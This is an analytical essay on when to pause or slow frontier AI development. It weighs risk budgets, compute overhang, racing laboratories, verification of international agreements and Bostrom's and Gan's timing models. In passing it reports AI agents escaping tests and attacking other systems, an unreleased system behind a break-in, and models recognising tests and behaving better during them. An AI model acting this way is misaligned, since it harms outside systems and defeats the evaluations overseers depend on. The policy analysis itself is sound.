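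Suppose attackers have a 30 percent chance of finding the flaws before the usual migration ends in 2030. With a warning, organizations finish in 2028, when the attackers' chance has reached only 10 percent, so the warning removes 20 percentage points of risk. Now suppose that building models strong enough to give the warning also gives attackers similar models sooner, raising their chance by 2028 to 25 percent. The gain falls to 5 points. If their chance rose above 30 percent, people would have been safer if nobody had built the models.

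In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, without affecting any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), responded that there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes than in the middle of a migration, when cryptographers can still easily discard a weak candidate. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptography relies on.

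The replacements aren't beyond doubt either. Days before the December 5 announcement, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The research allows no practical attack, and the companies say it is unrelated to the weaknesses they reported, but Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. Security specialists therefore recommend "crypto-agility", designing systems so that owners can swap schemes without rebuilding everything. An organization can do that work now and benefit from it whichever scheme fails next.

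### Do institutions use quiet years?

None of the Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations has to wait for a stronger model. The institute wrote them in response to the AI employees' letter of July 2026, and chose measures that would cost little or bring other benefits even if automating AI research turned out to be harmless. Six concern verification, which would let companies or countries check that others are keeping an agreement about how they use AI chips. Even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on this. Researchers also need hardware to practise on, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars.

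Verification matters for pacing because a vague promise is hard to police. If inspectors can't tell dangerous training from ordinary use, governments may have to shut down whole data centers to be sure nobody is cheating. The institute warns that pacing could then become a euphemism for pausing. Several years of engineering work might give governments a more precise option. Engineers can do most of that work on existing chips, but they also have to test the technology against people trying to cheat.

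The same goes for the staff who would run such a system. The institute wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. It had earlier recommended 184 staff, and has also suggested placing some of them inside AI companies. The America First Policy Institute suggested $50 million to $100 million. These sums are tiny compared with what companies spend on AI, but a new office needs time to hire people and learn to test models well. The UK AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, could investigate Mythos 5's supply-chain attack in 2026 because it already had people who knew how.

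Laws are also slow because enforcement can begin long after they come into force. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but the European Commission could not use its main powers over general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. The Next Web reported that the Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month, after AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked other systems. The Commission could consider investigating within months of the incidents because legislators had written the law years before.

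Legislators can also reverse progress during quiet years. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Most had been due to start in August 2026. At the United Nations, governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before agreeing in November 2026 to start developing rules, the Science Diplomat reported. They gave experts two years to draft a text and left open whether it would be binding.

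In the United States, a gap in the law became obvious only after an accident. The Institute for Progress points out that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A May 2025 bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies was still pending when the institute wrote more than a year later.

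These cases suggest that institutions do some useful work in quiet periods and much more after a shock. Suppose an agency needs 36 months of full-time work before it can supervise frontier developers, and that it works at a quarter of full speed until a shock frightens the legislature. After three quiet years it still needs 27 months of full-time work, far longer than an eight-month buffer. A planner who assumed that three years of waiting would finish the job would badly overestimate w.

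Supporters of "build to learn" can argue from this that if only shocks make governments act, stronger models will provide them, and it is better to have them early while the damage is small. The Hugging Face break-in did make people more willing to act, but existing models caused it, and the cryptographic weaknesses alarmed officials before anyone had used them in a known attack. Test results can sometimes frighten people enough to act, provided that developers publish them.

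The Institute for Progress worries that a frightened public will demand crude measures, such as a proposed ban on AI data centers. It would rather have officials and companies agree beforehand on what level of risk should trigger a response, and on how they would then move researchers and computing power from risky work to safety and defence. Even if they didn't follow the plan exactly, having worked through it would save them weeks of argument when they had little time.

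### Preparing for a threat that nobody has seen

Defenders who start early may prepare for the wrong threat. A government that spends a decade preparing for one engineered virus could face a different one, and a company could harden its software against attacks that AI agents never attempt. One might conclude that defenders need to see the dangerous capability first, which would again favour building it soon.

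The usual reply is that broad measures work against many threats. A respirator works regardless of which virus is in the air, and backups help a hospital after any attack that destroys its data. The post-quantum standards are a better example, because cryptographers designed them to resist quantum computers and they are also unaffected by the weaknesses AI has found. HAWK is a partial counterexample, because it was also designed to resist quantum computers but AI found a weakness in it.

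Broad measures usually protect less well than a defence designed for the right threat. Suppose there are five possible threats, and a broad measure would cut the harm from any of them by 30 percent. A targeted defence would cut the harm by 80 percent if planners picked the right threat, and would do nothing otherwise.

| What planners know | Chance of picking the right threat | Average cut from a targeted defence | Best choice |
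|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 16% | Broad measure (30%) |
| Results of tests on existing models | 40% | 32% | Targeted defence (32%) |
| What a stronger model can do | 60% | 48% | Targeted defence (48%) |

With these invented figures, seeing the stronger model improves the average result by 16 percentage points over what existing models allow, less than the 40 that front-loading had to add in the two-period example. The gain disappears if the targeted defence takes longer to build than the buffer lasts. Knowledge of a specific threat is most useful when people can act on it quickly, such as by patching a program or adding a sequence to a DNA screening list. It is least useful for factories and building ventilation, where people have to commit long before they know what the threat will be.

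Toner limits her argument to misuse by people and is much less hopeful about systems that escape human control. She writes that people have long experience of new tools being misused, but none of machines more capable than themselves. Some of the same defences would still help. The takeover that Amodei fears would depend on agents hijacking a huge number of computers, and they could hijack fewer if owners had repaired the flaws. Faster detection of a new virus would help whether a person or an AI had released it. But developers could not use any of these measures to check whether a model's good behaviour in testing is genuine, and a sufficiently capable system might find ways around defences designed against human attackers.

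## What does waiting cost?

Waiting helps defenders only if their defences remove more danger than the extra months add. While frontier developers wait, the models already in use continue to pose a risk each month, rivals may keep building, open models catch up, and the supply of computing power grows. Delay also postpones AI's benefits, which a risk budget doesn't count.

### Danger from time and danger from progress

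The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a model in which the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Society passes through each level of technology once, so the total hazard is

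H = ∫ δ(A) / v(A) dA,

where δ(A) is the hazard at technology level A and v(A) is the speed at which society passes through that level. Doubling the speed through a dangerous stretch halves the time spent there, and so halves the hazard it contributes. People living through the acceleration may see the yearly danger rise sooner and think it reckless, even though the total has fallen. Stopping for good is the worst choice, because any constant hazard leads to catastrophe eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than today's, but people would have to survive the nuclear standoffs all over again.

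Speed helps only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, because otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the hazard to rise with technology at first, then fall because richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner, described the same rise and fall.

Everything that affects the hazard must also speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k and makes the world more dangerous, while safety measures improve with time alone and divide the hazard by (1 + t)². If the hazard starts at 0.05 a year, the total hazard over all future years is 0.05/(1 − k), which is 0.10 when k is 0.5 and 0.50 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Faster AI development resembles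 this example if lawmaking, respirator production and software repair continue at their usual pace.

Danger that comes from progress itself is a form of step hazard. If it doesn't depend on the speed of progress, the only way to lower the total is to give up some risky experiments permanently. A later version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that faster growth raises this danger if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

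The table uses the earlier example of a model with a state hazard of 0.002 a month, whose successor brings a step hazard of 0.03. It compares a case in which speed doesn't affect the step hazard with one in which advancing twice as fast doubles it.

| Months taken to advance | State hazard | Step hazard, speed irrelevant | Total | Step hazard, speed dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.070 |
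| 10 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.070 | 0.015 | 0.055 |

If speed doesn't affect the risk of the advance, the developer minimizes total risk by hurrying. If speed is dangerous, total risk is lowest when the advance takes about 12 months. Standing still isn't best in either case, because the state hazard keeps adding up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the rate of growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. But this conclusion concerns technology in general, and it leaves open whether AI is now advancing faster or slower than the safest rate. A pause of a year or two also adds much less risk than permanent stagnation, since the state hazard it adds accumulates only while it lasts.

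### A 12-month pause that teaches nothing

Gan applies this accounting to AI. His scenario runs from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which takes 18 months at full speed. In this scenario, the probability of catastrophe along the way is 75 percent. Computing power doubles every six months, and a laboratory needs four times as much to do research twice as fast, so its research speed doubles each year even before better models start to help.

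Suppose the laboratory learns nothing from safety research and pauses for the first 12 months. The pause adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. When the laboratory resumes, it has four times as much computing power and works twice as fast as it would have at the start. This advantage shrinks, but the laboratory still passes through the final level 35 percent faster than it would have without the pause. Development takes 11.2 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays completion by only 5.2 months.

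Spending less time at the later, more dangerous levels saves 0.201 of state hazard. The step hazard doesn't change, because the laboratory takes the same steps. The change in cumulative hazard is therefore

0.028 − 0.201 = −0.173,

which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70 percent.

The pause helps because the laboratory spends more time with a fairly safe model and less with dangerous ones. A later pause reduces the risk afterwards by about as much, but the laboratory uses a more dangerous model while it waits. A pause that starts at month 12.8 leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged, and one that starts at month 15 raises it by 7.7 percentage points. If every model had the same state hazard, a pause would add danger whenever it began, because it would only lengthen the process. A steady slowdown does worse here than an early pause. Limiting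 capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power stretches development to 30 months and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

### When the overhang makes things worse

The saving in this calculation comes from a compute overhang, which people usually cite as a reason not to pause. The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" and warns that it could lead to a very fast takeoff once an international agreement collapses. Gan's result holds only if moving through a level faster doesn't make the step more dangerous. That is doubtful, because a hurried developer has less time to test each model and act on warnings.

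Suppose instead that advancing twice as fast makes each step twice as dangerous, as in the right-hand columns of the table, and keep Gan's other numbers. Step hazard makes up half of the full-speed total, or 0.693. After the pause the laboratory moves between 35 and 100 percent faster than before, which raises the step hazard by about 41 percent, or 0.287. The change in cumulative hazard becomes

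0.028 − 0.201 + 0.287 = +0.114,

and the probability of catastrophe rises to about 78 percent. With these numbers, the pause breaks even if doubling the speed makes each step a little over one and a half times as dangerous. Nobody has measured how the danger of an AI advance depends on its speed, so the calculation can't settle whether an overhang helps or hurts.

A regulator could prevent the fast restart by capping the share of computing power the laboratory can use for research. After a year, an eighth of the laboratory's computing power can do the research that once took half, so a cap of one eighth would keep development at its original pace. If nobody learned anything during the pause, it would then add only the 0.028 from waiting. But companies can build up more than computing power during a pause. The AI Futures Project warns that they might generate training data for later use, and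 that engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

### When other companies keep going

In Gan's model of racing laboratories, one company can achieve little by slowing down alone. Gan calculates that when three laboratories race and each bears a third of the hazard its own speed adds, a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under a rule that binds all three and is set to maximize their joint payoff, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough.

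Under that common rule, development takes 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe is 6 percent instead of 75. If one laboratory adopts the rule's pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, cutting the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 percent to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 percent to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

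The size of these effects depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. He chose the strength of competition so that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into capability research. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the common rule lowers that probability by 21 percentage points instead of 69. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that the danger depends on market structure and institutions as well as technology.

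In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Its audits could still lower the danger by making companies put more effort into safety.

### How soon would a foreign rival catch up?

A government that restrains its own companies also has to consider companies abroad. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so during a halt China would gradually run out of things to copy.

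Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) expresses this reply as a formula. Let u be the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. If the follower had been keeping pace until then,

catch-up time / original lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

With no copying, the ratio is 1 and a six-month lead lasts six months. If copying supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress, u is 3.9 and the same lead lasts a year. Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's estimates to get this percentage, so it isn't independent evidence for them. To match those estimates, copying would have to supply 94 percent if the lead were four months and 58 percent if it were eight.

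The risk of theft strengthens the case for slowing down. The AI Futures Project thinks US companies are nowhere near able to protect their models from a determined government, so racing to superhuman AI might give China the same capabilities almost immediately. If the companies slowed down while improving their security, the United States might have a larger lead when it mattered most.

A country can use up its lead only once. In Gan's scenario, if the leader halts capability research, the follower overtakes it after 12 months. The leader can stay ahead much longer by keeping a little research going, because the follower's own research is slow. Devoting 0.5 percent of its computing power to capability research keeps the leader ahead for about 20 months, and about 0.9 percent is enough to keep it ahead indefinitely.

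Staying ahead doesn't remove the danger from the rival's models. If both countries race, the probability of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 80 percent. A 12-month pause with safety research lowers it to 29 percent if only the leader pauses and 27 percent if both do, so an agreement adds little to a pause that short. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the probability to 7 percent.

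These low figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes development. If the follower's models stay dangerous until it finishes too, the 24-month joint pause leaves the probability at 79 percent. Gan's case for long joint pauses therefore depends on whether the first country to finish can protect everyone else.

Some domestic rules can backfire when a rival keeps racing. A cap on monthly risk lowers the probability of catastrophe from the leader's own models from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the worldwide probability from 80 to 97 percent. The cap slows the leader mostly near the end, which lets an unregulated rival catch up when models are most dangerous.

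### What open models add

Developers of open models are followers too, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The Institute for Progress estimates that open models trail frontier models by eight months. If frontier companies paused, open models would catch up, though perhaps in more than eight months, since their developers also learn from the leaders. Criminals would then have models as capable as any in existence. Defenders would also get less warning of the next capability, because the followers would start level with the leaders when development resumed.

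Some of the hazard from open models would exist even without a pause, because today's best model would still have an open equivalent in about eight months, and stronger ones would follow. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model, each level of technology replaces the hazard of the level before, and in Gan's scenario the danger ends when development is complete. Under either assumption, waiting prolongs exposure to the existing hazard. But people can keep using downloaded models whatever happens at the frontier.

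The hazard from open models is a reason not to wait only if stronger models would reduce it, for example by repairing the software that criminals attack. Suppose open models carry a hazard of 0.003 a month, and a stronger frontier model would help defenders cut that to 0.001. A 12-month delay would then add 0.024 to the cumulative hazard.

Openness might also weaken the race among laboratories. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace the common rule sets. But the model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also receive the findings.

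### Agreements that weaken as computing power grows

The AI Futures Project's Plan A has the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centers. While both countries pause, neither openly gains on the other, but each can still cheat. Gan points out that computing power keeps growing during such a pause, so a secret program started later would take less time to reach the level at which the leader paused. In his scenario, a program started when the pause begins takes 12 months to reach that level, while one started two years later takes only 5.7 months.

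The countries need to catch cheating before it succeeds, so a shorter catch-up time requires more intensive monitoring. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1 for an open race. A cheater caught in time gets only the race payoff of 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches about 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. The table shows what each country must pay for monitoring to keep the chance that high.

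| Months into the pause | Time for a cheat to catch up (months) | Monitoring cost | Payoff from cooperating after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After about 19 months, both countries would do better in the open race than by cooperating, so they would rather let the agreement lapse. The capability gap between them hasn't changed, so officials who watched only that gap would see no sign of trouble. Although the monitoring means that a country would lose on average by cheating, cheating would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

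Gan invented the payoffs, so the 19-month figure is not a forecast. It also depends on how similar the countries are. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but stayed six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement would fail from the start at the same monitoring cost. The model also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In this scenario, the leader would still finish development first even after successful cheating.

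Several changes would make the agreement last longer. If the countries also verify that both do the same amount of safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts about 25 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32 months. Slower growth in computing power would also help. In Gan's model, the agreement ends in month 19 if computing power doubles every six months, but in month 11 if it doubles every three. An agreement that also limited new chips would therefore last longer and leave a smaller overhang when it ended.

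## Must the dangerous system exist before it can be made safe?

A risk budget leaves out the people who die of cancer, heart disease or old age while society waits for AI that might have cured them. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* centers on these people and makes the most developed formal case for building the dangerous system quickly, then pausing to study it before release. He summarizes the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to hurry depends on an assumption about whose deaths count, and the advice to pause depends on one about when safety research works best, so a reader can accept either without the other.

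### Deaths during the wait

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choices are to launch it now or never, launching gives them more expected years as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

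A planner who can choose the date has a harder problem, because safety work lowers the risk while people keep dying of other causes. Let r be the rate at which safety work reduces the remaining risk. People die at a rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, which would fall to m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. From the formulas in Bostrom's appendix, the planner should launch when the risk has fallen to

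p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Suppose launching today carries a 50 percent risk of killing everyone, and each year of waiting cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points. Over that year 2.5 percent of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting adds deaths equal to only 1.25 percent of the population. Once the risk is down to 19 percent, another year would lower it by about 2 points and add deaths equal to about 2 percent of the population, so the planner launches.

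| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, starting from 50% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |
| 99% | 11.9 months | 0.5% |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favor an early launch. At 1 percent a year, waiting a year removes half a percentage point of risk but loses more than a point to deaths, so the planner gives up on safety work and launches despite the risk. At 99 percent, almost all the danger is gone within a year, and waiting longer would reduce the risk very little.

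Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the next few years, which makes short waits look worse than they are. It implies about 200 million deaths a year, but he notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent of the world's population. A planner who faces a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year should wait eight months and launch at a risk of 19 percent if the death rate is 2.5 percent. If it is 0.8 percent, she should wait about 11 years and launch at 6 percent. (The true wait is slightly shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.) Bostrom's later models use the same 2.5 percent, so their optimal waits are probably too short as well.

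Binder published a simpler model of this kind in 2021, which Bostrom credits. The planner's only goal is humanity's survival, and waiting is risky because something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might end humanity first. The planner should launch the AI once the relative increase in the chance of success from another year of safety work is no greater than the yearly chance of such a disaster. Gan adapts this condition to work out what a month of pausing is worth.

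Binder's goal leads to much longer waits. If other disasters carry a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and AI risk falls by 10 percent a year, the planner should wait until AI risk is below 1 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that takes about 38 years, compared with 9.4 in Bostrom's model.

### A burst of learning

Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress. Before the system exists, researchers can study weaker ones and develop theory, but they don't know which design will matter, so he expects moderate progress. Once they have the real system, they can probe it under controlled conditions, raise its capabilities slowly and use it to help with the research. He expects this to produce a burst of progress, followed by diminishing returns as they run out of easy problems.

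In his scenarios, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 3.6 months after the system arrives and 25 percent for the year after that. It then falls by 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and by 2 percent a year from then on. The first 1.3 years of work on the real system therefore remove 48 percent of the risk that remained when it arrived. Without the system, researchers reducing risk by 5 percent a year would need nearly 13 years to do as much.

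This version of the model also discounts future years by 3 percent, treats life after a successful launch as twice as good, and gives extra years less weight in a life that is already long. The next table shows the best pause after the system arrives, assuming risk falls by 5 percent a year both before the system exists and after the burst. The percentages at the top are the risk if the system could be launched today.

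| System arrives | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

Many of the answers are exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years because Bostrom assumes that progress slows down at those points. The model supports stopping for as long as the burst lasts, but the length of the burst is one of his assumptions.

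He also lets the planner shorten the first phase. The following results are for a system that would otherwise arrive in ten years.

| Risk of launching today | Best launch date, arrival fixed | Best launch date, arrival can be sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.1 years from now | 3.6 months from now |
| 20% | 10.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 11.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 11.3 years | 7.2 years |
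| 95% | 11.3 years | 10.0 years |

For risks of 5 to 50 percent, the planner would skip the first phase if she could and spend all the remaining time on the pause. Even at 95 percent, she would want the system more than a year early so that the burst is over by year ten.

### Why hurry, and why stop?

Bostrom's results for steady progress under the same values show what the burst contributes. When risk starts at 80 percent and falls by a steady 10 percent a year, the planner launches after 12.5 years. With the burst, she launches after 8.0 years. The risk at launch is about 21 percent in both cases, so she uses nearly all of the extra learning to launch sooner. When the starting risk is lower, the burst mainly makes the launch safer instead. At 20 percent, she waits 1.3 years with the burst and 1.1 without it, and the risk at launch is 10 percent instead of 18.

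The advice to hurry rests mainly on the deaths that would occur during the wait. One planner in the last table faces a 50 percent risk. If she builds the system at once and pauses for 1.3 years, the risk at launch is 26 percent. If she lets it arrive in ten years and then pauses for the same time, the risk is 16 percent, because researchers get the same burst of progress during the pause plus ten years of ordinary progress. Hurrying therefore adds about 10 percentage points of catastrophe risk. Bostrom's planner accepts this because, at an annual death rate of 2.5 percent, 22 percent of people now alive would die during those ten years.

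At today's actual death rate, only about 8 percent of people would die during the ten years, so the slow plan comes out ahead instead if we don't discount later years. A person alive today would have about a 78 percent chance of surviving both the ten years and the launch under the slow plan, compared with 74 percent under the fast one. At the model's death rate, the chance under the slow plan is only 66 percent.

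Someone who only wants to minimize catastrophe should prefer the slow plan unless other dangers to humanity exceed about 1.3 percent a year. She would keep the late pause and lengthen it, but she would have no reason to reach it sooner. The burst of learning will come whenever the system does, so it adds nothing to c − w, the extra learning that comes only from early risk.

A deadline changes this. Suppose a rival will launch in five years whatever anyone else does, and that a careful developer who has a safer system ready by then can launch it instead. The risk of launching today is 50 percent, and ordinary progress cuts that risk by 5 percent a year. If the careful developer's system arrives only at the deadline, the risk at launch is 39 percent. If it arrives 1.3 years earlier, researchers can complete the whole burst of faster progress, and the risk falls to 22 percent. This is the best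 argument for building early that doesn't depend on how anyone values the deaths of people now alive. It justifies a head start of only 1.3 years, because progress after the burst is no faster than before the system existed. The argument fails if building sooner helps the rival launch sooner.

### If the burst or the pause doesn't come

Nobody has measured a burst of this kind. Amodei's view that researchers learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023 gives the idea some support. But if the real system recognizes when it is being tested, as newer models increasingly do, researchers could learn less from it than from its weaker predecessors.

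Bostrom adds testing to one version of the model. The planner doesn't know the starting risk, and researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 20 percent risk passes a test four times out of five, so the tests are good at catching terrible systems but poor at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. When the system arrives in five years and ordinary progress is 5 percent a year, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk, because a planner who sees good results launches sooner. The model does not include systems that recognize a test and behave better during it.

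Competition may rule out a pause of 1.3 years, since Bostrom writes that any lead the front-runner has is only a few months. A short pause would still be worth a lot if he is right that safety work progresses in a burst once the real system exists. By his figures, four months of work on that system removes 31 percent of the risk, and eight months removes 37 percent.

If developers can't pause, most of the case for hurrying disappears when the risk is high. A developer who must launch the system as soon as it is built benefits only from the ordinary safety progress made before then. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the planner in Bostrom's model would want to take 8.4 years to build the system. A company that expects to launch as soon as it can therefore shouldn't cite his model as a reason to build quickly.

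A system may also be dangerous before its release. In the model, an unreleased system cannot cause a catastrophe, so researchers can study it without risk. In Gan's model, however, both training and running the system are hazardous, and a late pause can't prevent earlier harm. The AI system behind most of the Hugging Face break-in had not yet been released.

Bostrom considers a world that becomes more dangerous once such systems are possible, for example because criminals use specialized AI to make biological weapons. Doubling the death rate at that point shortens the best pause, from 9.4 to 3.6 months for a system that arrives in five years with a starting risk of 20 percent. A shorter pause makes sense if launching the system would end the danger, but it would be the wrong response to signs that the system itself was trying to escape.

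### Whose lives count?

Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves those of future generations for later work. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this caveat "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions others will draw from his paper. Haggstrom also argues that most people would refuse even a small chance of extinction in exchange for a very long life. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone takes such a gamble, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

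A forum post, *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that many people care whether the human species continues, apart from what happens to them and their families. It also notes that the model omits outcomes worse than extinction.

In the comments on his paper, Bostrom replied that he regards the interests of existing people as only one part of morality, but one worth working out separately. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

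Another commenter tested how much the results depend on that indifference by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. When the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch, by Bostrom's formula, drops from 19 percent to 6 percent. So a fairly small concern for the future is enough to overturn the advice to hurry, at least in this case.

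Even people who care only about themselves would disagree about when to launch. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to favor an earlier launch than the young and comfortable would, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. According to the forum post, elderly Western politicians would also have a personal reason to rush.

Better medicine would weaken that reason. If treatments developed without superintelligence cut the death rate to 1/1,400 when the system arrives in five years, the best pause for a starting risk of 50 percent grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely this is, and one commenter considered that a serious gap. Bostrom answered that progress against aging has been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late.

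### Pauses that backfire

Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Poor rules could load safety researchers with paperwork, and an exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. Development might also shift to less careful countries, or resume with a compute overhang. He also worries that a temporary ban could become permanent, partly because the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer.

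He is most comfortable with the front-runner using up its lead, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but brings more of these dangers. A tightly enforced international ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent. He thinks the United States and China might still agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centers are idle.

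Several of these warnings also apply to the late pause he recommends. If the front-runner leads by only a few months, a pause of 1.3 years needs a government or an international agreement to hold rivals back. Officials would have to negotiate the pause and train inspectors while developers were still hurrying to build the system.

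## When does a pause for safety research cut the most risk?

Bostrom's case for a late pause is weaker if models are already dangerous before their release, as Gan assumes. Developers who pause late take the earlier steps without the protection of the pause's research, and they spend the pause running a more dangerous model. Gan's model also includes the main reason to wait, which is that stronger AI systems may make safety research more productive. He uses the model to ask when a laboratory should pause if it can do so only once, for 12 months.

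### Capability, knowledge and hazard

In Gan's 18-month scenario, capability (F) rises from 0, when AI can fully automate coding, to 1, when it outperforms top experts. The laboratory takes 15 months to reach 0.5 but only 3 more to reach 1, because computing power keeps growing and better models speed up research.

Gan measures safety knowledge, S, by the protection it gives. The hazard at any moment is

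λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the monthly state hazard of a model of capability F, Ḟ is how fast capability is rising, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. The last factor reduces both hazards by the same proportion, and each 0.69 rise in S halves both.

Suppose h is 0.02 a month, k is 0.3 and capability is rising at a rate Ḟ of 0.1 a month. With no safety knowledge, the hazard is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.05 a month. If S is 0.69, the hazard halves to 0.025 a month. If the laboratory then pauses, Ḟ falls to zero and only the state hazard remains, which safety knowledge has halved from 0.02 to 0.01 a month.

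At full speed, the monthly hazard starts at 0.0047 and climbs to 1.20. Half of the hazard is state hazard, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last 3 months.

### What is one month of pausing worth?

Suppose the laboratory pauses briefly for safety research and then resumes its old pace. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead, w the state hazard of the current model, and m the knowledge that a month of research adds to S.

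A pause of Δ months adds about wΔ of hazard while the laboratory stands still. It also raises S by mΔ, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−mΔ). For a short pause this is about 1 − mΔ, so the new knowledge removes about mΔA. The net saving per month is therefore

v = mA − w.

At the start of the scenario, a 75 percent probability of catastrophe means that A is 1.386. The first model's state hazard is 0.0024 a month, and research at its usual level adds 0.0861 to S each month. The first month of pausing is worth

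0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024 ≈ 0.117.

The formula gives the following values later in development.

| Month | Capability | Hazard ahead (A) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Value of a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
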